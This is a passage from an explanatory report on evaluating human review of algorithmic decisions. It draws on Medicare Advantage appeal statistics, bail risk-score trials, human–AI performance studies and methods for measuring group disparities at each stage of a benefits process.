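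According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials every year from 2019 to 2024, and 67% in 2025. KFF calculated the 2025 figure differently, so the rate may not have fallen as sharply as it appears.

For 2024, KFF could divide the number of successful appeals by the number of appeals. For 2025, insurers had to publish only percentages, so KFF averaged these, weighting each insurer by its membership. If two insurers have a million members each, and one overturns 90% of 9,000 appealed denials while the other overturns 40% of 1,000, together they overturn 8,500 of 10,000, or 85%, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Among real insurers, Kaiser Permanente overturned 40% of appealed denials in 2025, and a year earlier people had appealed only 1.6% of its denials. It therefore counts for much more in an average weighted by membership than in one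 weighted by appeals.

The 2025 figure may also mix different levels of appeal. In its published guidance, Medicare tells insurers to combine internal and external reviews. Suppose an insurer receives 100 appeals and overturns 81. The other 19 go automatically to an independent reviewer, who overturns 2. If the insurer counts those 19 reviews as further appeals, its overturn rate falls from 81% to 70% (83 / 119), although its treatment of patients hasn't changed.

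The 2025 figure also excludes urgent requests and covers only six large insurers, which together have 69% of Medicare Advantage members. The overturn rate may have fallen, but we can't tell without calculating it the same way for both years. An agency that publishes an overturn rate should give the number of appeals and successful appeals at each level, so that readers can do this calculation themselves.

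### Where reversals cluster

Appeals can show where to look for errors, although they can't measure the overall error rate. National totals hide large differences between services, as the HHS Office of Inspector General found in two reports on care after a hospital stay. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. The insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all their denials for skilled nursing, nearly twice the share for all services that year. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, between 17.1% and 99.1% of the skilled nursing denials were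 wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

Overturn rates were much lower for two more expensive services. The companion report, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. Insurers may have had better reasons for these denials, or they may have been less willing to reverse them when more money was at stake, and the appeal results don't show which. For rehabilitation, the overturn rate ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers, so patients' chances on appeal may have depended heavily on which company covered them.

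The results for naviHealth show why it helps to look at denial and overturn rates together. It processed half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed their own and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed. The overturn rate for everyone else must also have been high, at about 92% if people appealed all denials equally often. naviHealth's higher denial rate stands out more, though it could partly reflect the patients it dealt with.

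Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation, far above its rate for nursing facilities. The court in Minnesota accepted evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either service, so it would be a mistake to attribute these high rates to the tool.

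Becker's also reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that people appealed. At that rate, we can learn almost nothing about an individual case from the result of its appeal. Either nearly all of the contested denials were wrong, or the company gave way to nearly anyone who objected. Both are troubling. If the company gave way, patients who objected got the care they asked for, while those who accepted the denial went without it or paid for it themselves.

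### Learning from the reasons

A single successful appeal can expose a fault that affects many cases. In one payment dispute described in the inspector general's 2022 report, an insurer refused to pay for a prostate cancer patient's radiation therapy because its software misread the dates of an approval. The provider sent a screenshot of the approval, and the insurer paid the claim and corrected the software. Another insurer discovered a programming error when the auditors asked about a rejected physical therapy claim, and reported that the error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

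An agency should record why each appeal succeeded. Useful categories include an overlooked document, a misread rule, a software fault, new evidence, a change in the person's circumstances, and a concession without a finding of error. If the agency finds that reviewers misread a rule, it should search for everyone refused under that rule, including people who didn't appeal. Ten reversals for the same reason may justify such a search even if the overall overturn rate is low.

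The reasons are also more useful to reviewers than the rate, because they show what to change. A reviewer who learns that they overlooked a second payslip in six files knows what to look for next time. If they are told only that 30% of their refusals were overturned on appeal, they may start granting doubtful claims to keep the figure down.

### When few appeals succeed

A low overturn rate is reassuring only if the appeal body is good at recognising errors. Like an override rate, it can be the same for good and bad work. Suppose two offices have appeal bodies that never overturn a correct decision. At the first, 10% of the appealed decisions are wrong, and the appeal body finds them all. At the second, 50% are wrong, but the appeal body finds only a fifth of them. Both offices report an overturn rate of 10%. Cigna's internal appeal over the vitamin D test was a similarly weak check to the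 second office's.

To tell the two offices apart, an independent reviewer has to re-examine a random sample of failed appeals without seeing the appeal body's ruling. Medicare Advantage comes close, because every denial that an insurer upholds on appeal goes to the independent reviewer. Patients don't choose which cases go forward, so the 9% overturn rate in 2019 covers all of those denials. The 46% overturn rate for outside medical reviewers in Medicaid covers only the 5% of upheld denials that someone pursued. That rate is evidence that Medicaid plans upheld some denials they should have reversed, but not that they were wrong in nearly half of all the cases they upheld.

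Even the 9% depends on how good the independent reviewer is, which planted cases could test.

### Auditing the refusals nobody appealed

Since most of the uncertainty comes from decisions that nobody appealed, an agency should draw a random sample from those. The invented agency has 3,210 such refusals in the month. Suppose it re-examines 300 of them and finds 18 wrong. It also re-examines all 250 appealed refusals, to check that the appeal body was right:

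| Refusals | Number | Re-examined | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned on appeal | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Upheld on appeal | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Not appealed | 3,210 | 300 | 193 |
| All | 3,460 | 550 | 383 (11.1%) |

Allowing for the sample's usual margin of error, between about 8.6% and 13.6% of all refusals were wrong. Appeals alone would have narrowed that share only to between 5.5% and 98.3%. If the agency can't re-examine every appeal, it can sample those too and weight the results. It should also match each appeal to the month of the original refusal, because some appeals arrive late.

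The agency can also use the audit to estimate what share of its wrong refusals are corrected on appeal. Here, appeals corrected 190 of an estimated 383, or about half. In the Medicare Advantage audit, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong denials after three months. This share can fall while the overturn rate stays the same. If the agency made its appeal form harder to find and half as many people appealed in each group, it would receive 125 appeals and overturn 95, which is still 76%. But about 290 wrong refusals would go uncorrected, instead of about 190.

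## Whether decisions are better with review than without it

Each month, the invented agency's reviewers correct 400 errors and introduce 100. Whether that makes its decisions better depends on how much harm each error does. The net benefit of review takes this into account:

net benefit = harm per error × (errors prevented − errors introduced), added up over each type of error

On the figures used earlier, the agency's errors divide into refusals of valid claims and payments of invalid ones as follows:

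| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | All errors | Harm if a refusal counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Prevented by reviewers | 18 | 382 | 400 | 472 |
| Introduced by reviewers | 98 | 2 | 100 | 492 |
| With review | 380 | 320 | 700 | 2,220 |

If wrongful refusals and wrongful payments do equal harm, review has a net benefit of 400 − 100 = 300 fewer errors a month. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the net benefit is 5 × (18 − 98) + (382 − 2) = −20. Review then does slightly more harm than good, because the harm to the 80 more people who wrongly lose their benefits outweighs the harm avoided by preventing 380 wrongful payments.

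The factor of five is a value judgement, and people will disagree about it. The agency can avoid some of the argument by publishing the break-even point. Here it is 380 / 80 = 4.75, so review is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is less than 4.75 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

With the factor of five, the total consists of a net benefit of 88 from reviewing refusals and a net loss of 108 from reviewing grants. Yet reviewers spend 467 hours a month on grants and only 17 on refusals. If they opened every refusal file and judged it as accurately as the few they open now, they would approve 180 wrongly refused claims and about 20 invalid ones, for a net benefit of 880. That would take about 170 hours. The agency should therefore move its reviewers from grants to refusals before it considers abolishing review.

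Measuring net benefit takes fewer reference decisions than measuring the detection rate. When a reviewer accepts a recommendation, the decision is the same as it would have been without review, so accepted cases don't affect net benefit. The agency only needs reference decisions for overrides, or for a random sample of overrides in each direction. But net benefit compares review only with letting the system decide alone, so it doesn't show whether caseworkers would do better without the system.

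### When the right answer never appears

An investigator can usually establish whether a claimant was entitled to a benefit, but a judge at a bail hearing has to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. Researchers can eventually check that prediction if the judge releases the defendant, but they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done. They call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which cases can be labeled "right" or "wrong".

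Evaluators cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charges and criminal record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, explains that judges also respond to things the records leave out, such as signs of remorse. The defendants they jail may therefore differ from those they release even when their records match.

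The same review describes a second difficulty, called omitted payoffs. A judge passing sentence may care about retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime. Someone who scores the judge only on predicting crime may mistake these other goals for a lack of skill. Bail is easier to study than sentencing because the law often limits what judges may consider when deciding bail.

### Random assignment and silent running

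Random assignment avoids the problem of selective labels. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two equal groups and shows judges a risk score only for the second. In the first group, judges release 700 people, of whom 560 return to court and 140 don't. In the second, they release 720, of whom 590 return and 130 don't.

Because cases were assigned at random, each group contains roughly the same number of people who would return to court if released. Judges with the score released 30 more of these people, so they must have held 30 fewer needlessly. They also released 10 fewer people who missed court. The score therefore prevented about 40 errors per 1,000 cases, even though nobody knows the total number of people held needlessly in either group.

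This reasoning assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. The reasoning also assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't change how the judge decides the next, which is harder to believe because a judge may learn from the scores, come to rely on them or start ignoring them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes.

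One recommended design randomises decision-makers instead of cases. Some would always see the system's recommendation, some would never see it, and others would start or stop seeing it at staggered dates. A benefits agency could then compare reviewers who are used to the system with reviewers seeing it for the first time, to learn whether reviewers become more passive over time. It could also check whether reviewers who lose access do worse than those who never had it, which would suggest that their skills had faded.

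Randomly withholding human review is harder to justify than withholding a recommendation, because some people would face an automated decision that nobody checked. Researchers have to avoid knowingly disadvantaging anyone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, ruled out showing staff deliberately unfavourable scores for some applicants. It instead used two models that performed about equally well overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

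Silent running avoids much of the ethical problem. The organisation runs the system on every case, records the recommendation and hides it from the person deciding. It can then compare the recommendations with the decisions people made unaided, provided the recommendations would have been the same in live use. Reference decisions can settle which was right for benefit claims. With bail, silent running only narrows the selective labels problem to cases where the system would have recommended release but the judge held the person.

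Silent running also can't show what people will do once they see the recommendations. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing what a judge stands to lose by making certain decisions.

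### The trial in Dane County

The first randomised field trial of a risk score for judges ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula uses these ratings to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying. Judges saw the score and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

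*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. It counted a decision as an error if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble.

Seeing the score had little effect on judges' decisions and did not significantly change their error rate. They agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and 76% when they could, and they demanded cash bail in 25% of cases without the score and 26% with it.

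The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case. In the 943 cases where judges didn't see the score, their decisions differed from its recommendation 284 times. In 195 of these, the score recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the researchers could see the outcome. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail and the score didn't recommend it, so the outcome was hidden. The researchers calculated the best and worst results the score could have had, given the outcomes they couldn't see.

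Even with that uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judges' decisions did, whether or not the judges were given the score. It would have meant cash bail in about 36% of all cases. Differences in the opposite error, releasing people who then got into trouble, were generally not statistically significant. Recommendations from Llama 3, an openly available language model tested on the same information, were also harsher than the judges' decisions.

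Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked how much weight needless cash bail must have for judges to be a better choice than the score alone. For missed court dates, unaided judges were clearly better if one needless demand for bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, a weight of 0.35 was enough. Below these weights the results were inconclusive, and the score alone wasn't clearly better at any weight they tried.

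In the trial, human decisions were better than the score's alone, at least for anyone who gives enough weight to avoiding needless bail, but seeing the score did not improve those decisions. These are separate findings, so an organisation that tests only whether its staff do better with a system than without it will not find out whether their review improves on the system's decisions.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), again found modest changes in decisions and none in outcomes. People committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. The researchers' best guesses are that the score separated high and low risks poorly in Dane County, and that bail rarely affected behaviour. They estimated that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not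 on cash bail. If so, better predictions could have changed outcomes very little.

Before these results were available, the county announced in a memo that judges would get the score in all eligible cases from January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Strict and lenient judges

Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, which resembles a randomized trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this to study 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 and were shown an algorithm's recommendation in each. They overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

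The researchers wanted to know whether each judge's overrides led to less misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, than the algorithm would have allowed. Their method works like this for a judge who releases 80% of defendants:

1. Find the risk score below which the algorithm would also release 80%. Holding the release rate equal means that a lenient judge doesn't look unskilled merely for releasing more people.
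2. Take all defendants below that score, including those whom some judges jailed. The algorithm would have released every one of them.
3. Compare judges within this group. If those who release 80% of it see misconduct among 12% of the people they release, and those who release 90% see 13%, a straight line suggests 14% for a judge who releases everyone.
4. Compare the 14% with the misconduct rate among the people the judge actually released.

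The third step works only if cases are assigned to judges at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In this city, that was plausible among people arrested at the same time and place. The line must also continue in the same direction up to 100%, which is a modest extrapolation when many judges already release nearly everyone in the group. The judges must also be trying only to prevent misconduct. The law there required this, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new crimes.

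On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 90% estimate depends on cases having been assigned to judges by chance. An analysis that didn't use this fact could have shown only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse.

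Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a monthly report on overrides would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges put too much weight on uninformative details such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after a defendant in another of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime.

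The study's estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify who was good, so they are of limited help to an agency that wants to let only its best 10% of reviewers override the system. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A reviewer who interviews the person may learn more.

The two court studies made different comparisons, which may partly explain why they seem to disagree about whether people improve on an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. The Dane County study used a stricter cut-off, so some of the needless bail the score recommended came from that cut-off rather than from ranking defendants poorly. A looser cut-off might have narrowed the gap between the score and the judges. The score also seems to have predicted behaviour poorly,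 which made it easier to beat.

### Experiments with people, AI and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 laboratory experiments that tested people, AI, and the two together on the same tasks, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

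*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI, the combination of the two outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. If that pattern holds for review, a reviewer who improves a system's decisions may start to make them worse once the system itself improves.

Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and AI agents selected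 the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers made only small checks.

These averages don't show whether an agency's own review works, but they suggest what to try. In the 2026 analysis, human–AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the earlier experiments and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. Neither analysis proves cause and effect. Still, an agency that already audits its overrides could, with little extra work, tell reviewers which ones were right and see whether its net benefit rises.

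### What error counts leave out

Some people would want human review even if it prevented no errors. A person who loses their income may feel entitled to have someone listen, explain the decision and answer for it. In a talk on the Dane County trial, also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2025) gave one reason for keeping people in charge even when their decisions are worse: "we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable".

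This is a good objection to treating net benefit as the whole value of review, but it doesn't rescue every kind of review. A reviewer who rejects a claim without opening the file hasn't listened to anyone. An agency that defends its reviewers on these grounds should therefore measure whether they provide what it says they do:

- For dignity, it can count how many people had a chance to speak to the person deciding before an adverse decision took effect. It can also ask claimants whether they felt heard, and report the answers of those it refused separately, since people who got their money are likely to be more generous.
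- For explanation, it can give a sample of refusal letters to someone who hasn't seen the files and ask what facts led to each refusal. The indicator is the share of letters from which that person gets the reasons right.
- For accountability, it can draw decisions at random and check whether it can name the person responsible, show what evidence they looked at, and confirm that they had the authority to decide otherwise.

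Adding these figures to the net benefit would require putting a value on being heard, and any value would be arbitrary, so it is more honest to report the two side by side. The invented agency would then have to defend its present review to the 80 extra people a month who wrongly lose their benefits because of it. It might find that it can offer much of the same dignity and explanation with less harm to them, for example by having a caseworker phone everyone the system proposes to refuse.

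## Measuring group differences at each stage of a decision

The 80 extra people a month who wrongly lose their benefits because of review may come mostly from one ethnic group, and the agency's totals wouldn't show it. Comparing final refusal rates between groups is a first step, but any gap combines the effects of the system, the reviewers, claimants' decisions about whether to appeal, and the appeal body, and each calls for a different remedy.

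### Following two groups from claim to appeal

Suppose the invented agency follows 1,000 claimants from group X and 1,000 from group Y. The system recommends refusing 200 claimants in group X and 300 in group Y. Reviewers override 50 of these refusals in group X and 30 in group Y. For simplicity, they accept every recommendation to grant, and all of those recommendations are correct. Of the people still refused, 30 in group X appeal and 15 win, while 27 in group Y appeal and 18 win.

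| Refusals | Group X | Group Y | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the system | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) | 10 | 1.50 |
| After review | 150 (15%) | 270 (27%) | 12 | 1.80 |
| After appeals | 135 (13.5%) | 252 (25.2%) | 11.7 | 1.87 |

Review reduced refusals in both groups but widened the gap between them from 10 to 12 percentage points. Appeals then overturned 18 refusals in group Y and 15 in group X, which narrowed the gap slightly in percentage points. But the ratio of group Y's refusal rate to group X's rose, because appeals overturned only 6.7% of group Y's refusals, compared with 10% of group X's. An agency should publish both the difference and the ratio, with the counts, because if it publishes only one, it can pick the more flattering figure.

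To find where the gap arises, the agency divides by the number of people who reached each stage:

| Measure | Calculation | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusal rate | recommended refusals ÷ claims | 20% | 30% |
| Override rate for refusals | overrides ÷ recommended refusals | 25% | 10% |
| Detection rate for refusals | corrected errors ÷ wrong recommended refusals | 62.5% | 25% |
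| Appeal rate | appeals ÷ refusals after review | 20% | 10% |
| Overturn rate | successful appeals ÷ appeals | 50% | 67% |
| Reversal share | successful appeals ÷ refusals after review | 10% | 6.7% |

Only the detection rate needs reference decisions. The figures here assume that every override was right and that 40% of the recommended refusals in each group were wrong (80 in group X and 120 in group Y). On those assumptions, reviewers missed 30 errors in group X and 90 in group Y. Without the reference decisions, the agency couldn't rule out that reviewers overrode fewer of group Y's refusals because those refusals were more often correct.

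The overturn rate is the easiest of these figures to misread, because group Y's higher rate looks like an advantage. People in group Y appeal half as often as people in group X. If the appeal body decides every case correctly, appeals correct 15 of the 30 wrong refusals in group X but only 18 of the 90 in group Y. Group Y wins a larger share of its appeals partly because a larger share of its refusals were wrong.

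Multiplying the ratios for each stage gives the final ratio. Reviewers let 75% of group X's recommended refusals stand and 90% of group Y's, a ratio of 1.2. After appeals, 90% of group X's remaining refusals and 93.3% of group Y's still stood, a ratio of 1.04. The final ratio is therefore 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.04, or 1.87. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) derives a similar rule for a two-stage hiring process, under stated assumptions. The agency can use the rule to estimate the effect of changing one stage. If reviewers had overridden 25% of refusals in both groups and the later rates had stayed the same, the final gap would have been 7.5 points instead of 11.7.

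### When the final figures look fair

A process can also treat a group unfairly at one stage and still favour that group in the final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a written exam for state employees seeking permanent posts as supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. The state then chose among those who passed, and it promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white candidates.

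Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. The state argued that its final figures were a complete defence, but the court rejected this by five votes to four. The majority held that the law protects each person's opportunity to compete, so the state couldn't justify an unfair barrier to some Black employees by treating others well. The same reasoning applies to the benefits agency, because a generous appeal body would improve group Y's totals without helping anyone in group Y who never appealed.

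Gaps between groups can shrink or grow from one stage to the next. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel's *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem* found that officials in one American jurisdiction recommended detention more often for Black defendants than for white defendants of similar risk. It found no evidence that this led to a gap in release rates. In another jurisdiction, MDRC's *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pretrial Processes* found that gaps accumulated from one decision to the next.

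Checking each stage separately isn't always enough. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, show that two stages can each be fair while the whole process is very unfair, because the later decision may depend on who else is left. In their example, a company hires people into teams and later promotes the best performer on each team. If it hires equally able men and women at the same rate but puts the women on teams with stronger colleagues, fewer women will be promoted, even though each stage is fair on its own. This matters most where people compete for places, as in hiring, and less where each claim is decided independently.

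### Standards that can disagree

Whether a gap is unfair depends on the standard used. The simplest standard is equal outcome rates, under which the agency should refuse the same share of each group. Since exact equality is unlikely, organisations often allow some difference. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule in American guidelines from 1978. The EEOC (2024), the US regulator for discrimination at work, explains that federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

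The invented agency would pass this test. It ends up granting 74.8% of group Y's claims and 86.5% of group X's, a ratio of 86%, although it refuses group Y nearly twice as often. When most people succeed, even a large relative gap in refusals has little effect on the ratio of success rates. An agency that refused 1% of one group and 10% of another would also pass, with a ratio of 91%. The rule can give quite different results when applied to a single stage. Group Y's override rate for refusals is only 40% of group X's, far below the threshold. If the rule were applied to the overturn rate, group X would count as disadvantaged instead.

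The rule is also losing its legal force. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, called the guidelines unconstitutional. It objected that they create liability for unequal effects regardless of intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, a news item on a British website, reports that the regulator voted to drop the rule on 8 December 2026, though employers can still be liable for practices with unequal effects. An organisation can still use the ratio as a warning sign, but the 80% threshold was always arbitrary.

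Equal error rates are a more demanding standard because they compare people in the same position. Under this standard, the agency should wrongly refuse the same share of entitled claimants in each group. On the assumptions above, 880 people in group X and 820 in group Y are entitled. The system alone would have refused 9.1% of them in group X and 14.6% in group Y. After review and appeals, the figures are 1.7% and 8.8%. Human checking reduced wrongful refusals in both groups but widened the relative gap between them. Entitled people in group Y would have been 1.6 times as likely as those in group X to be wrongly refused by the system alone, and were about 5 times as likely after review and appeals.

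The outcome test compares how often decisions turned out well for each group. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, explain it with loans. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be applying a double standard by lending only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. The test is popular because it needs no data on the applicants the bank turned away.

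The outcome test is flawed because it measures an average, whereas discrimination in this sense concerns the threshold. In Gaebler and Goel's example, a bank lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, whatever their group. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, only because the first group has more applicants far above the threshold. The test would wrongly indicate that the bank had been stricter with the first group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, that this problem can mislead in practice.

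One solution is to compare only borderline cases. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) does this for defendants whom judges only just released. The method requires a setting like the bail courts described earlier, where cases are assigned to judges largely at random. Gaebler and Goel propose an easier test, which finds a double standard only if a group both gets loans less often and repays them more often. They prove that these two signs can't both be misleading if the groups' likelihoods of repaying satisfy a certain condition, which is roughly that applicants in one group are about as hard to judge as those in the other.

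The agency's reviewers fail this combined test. They upheld 90% of the refusals recommended for group Y, and 67% of those were correct. For group X, they upheld 75%, and 80% of those were correct. Both differences suggest that reviewers accept a refusal on weaker grounds when the claimant belongs to group Y. This conclusion would be less certain if group Y's files contained much less information, because its claims would then be harder to judge.

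Even an agency that treats both groups alike can't always satisfy every standard. Suppose it reforms its process so that, in both groups, it wrongly refuses 10% of the people who are entitled and correctly refuses 80% of those who aren't:

| Standard | What it compares | Group X | Group Y | Reference decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome rates | Share of claims refused | 18.4% | 22.6% | None |
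| Equal error rates | Share of entitled people refused | 10% | 10% | For grants and refusals |
| Outcome test | Share of refusals that were right | 52% | 64% | For refusals |

Error rates for entitled people are now equal, but group Y still gets more refusals, and the outcome test suggests bias against group X. The measures give different results because 12% of group X and 18% of group Y weren't entitled. Equal error rates are the most useful standard for judging reviewers, because a reviewer's job is to catch errors, not to even out differences between the groups' claims. Outcome rates are very easy to calculate, so they are a sensible way to decide where to audit first.

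### Unknown, small and overlapping groups

All these measures require the agency to know each person's group, and some people will decline to state theirs. In the Connecticut exam, 15 of the 329 candidates had no recorded race. Only 60% of those 15 passed, compared with 75% of all candidates, so they were not typical of the candidates as a whole.

An analyst can still calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. The Black pass rate would have been 79% of the white rate if all 9 unidentified candidates who passed were Black and all 6 who failed were white, and 60% if the reverse were true. Both figures are below the four-fifths threshold. With 150 unknowns instead of 15, the range would have been too wide to show whether the exam met it. Agencies should therefore report people of unknown group in a separate row.

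Some organisations fill in missing data by inferring a person's likely ethnicity from their surname or address. Mistakes in these guesses usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 80% of the people labelled X belong to group X, and likewise for Y. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the refusal rates after review would appear to be 17.4% and 24.6%, and a true gap of 12 percentage points would look like 7.2. But if the software mislabels mainly the members of group Y who live in wealthier areas, and the agency rarely refuses them, the gap will look larger than it is. Asking a random sample of claimants to state their group would show how often the guesses are wrong. Disability is even harder to infer from a name or address.

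Small groups produce unstable rates. Only four Hispanic candidates took the Connecticut exam, and three passed. Had one more failed, their pass rate would have dropped from 94% of the white rate to 63%. The worked example has the same weakness at the appeal stage. The usual 95% range for a difference between two groups is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases they are based on. The difference in override rates is 15 points, give or take 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference in overturn rates is 17 points, give or take 25, so one month of appeals can't show that the groups differ. The agency would have to pool several months of appeals. The American guidelines likewise allow evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

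People also belong to several groups at once, and a gap can vanish when an agency checks one characteristic at a time. Suppose the system recommends refusing 100 people in each of four groups, and reviewers override as follows:

| | Not disabled | Disabled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 20 | 15% |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 15% |
| All | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Override rates can be the same for men and women, and for disabled and non-disabled people, even when reviewers override refusals half as often for disabled women as for disabled men. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because two sexes, five ethnic groups and two disability statuses make 20 groups, many of them tiny, and some will stand out by chance. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, such as those that come up in complaints.

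The law may limit what an agency can collect. EU and UK data protection law specially protect information about ethnicity and health, so an organisation needs a specific legal ground to use it. UK law provides one for monitoring equality. In the United States, the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring employers to report on the make-up of their workforce. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission voted in December to end the annual reports by large companies. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that some companies had used the data to favour women and minorities. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and that it would make discrimination harder to prove.

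Lucas's concern is a good reason to control who sees the data. A benefits agency can store group membership apart from the case files, so that reviewers never see it and only a monitoring team can link the two. If the agency didn't collect the data at all, it couldn't detect bias in either direction. The workforce reports were also of limited use for this purpose, because they counted who held which kind of job and couldn't show at what stage an employer had turned people away.

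### Whether a gap reflects real differences

Groups may differ in income, health, work history or the kinds of claims they make, so unequal refusal rates don't prove unequal treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes earlier Supreme Court rulings on "the myriad of innocent causes that may lead to statistical imbalances". In its view, anyone who sues must show that a specific practice caused the gap. Stage-by-stage figures would help to show this because they separate what the system did from what the reviewers did.

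Analysts often answer the objection by adjusting for the differences statistically, but they have to decide which ones to adjust for. *Discrimination In Multi-Phase Systems* warns that raw gaps can overstate or understate discrimination, while adjusting for the wrong things can remove part of the discrimination itself. *Understanding racial disparities in pretrial detention recommendations to shape policy reform* attributes up to 79% of the racial gap in detention recommendations to official policy, mostly the weight it gives to criminal history. An analyst who adjusted for criminal history would find a much smaller gap. But if the police had arrested Black people more readily in the past, the adjustment would hide the effect of that discrimination.

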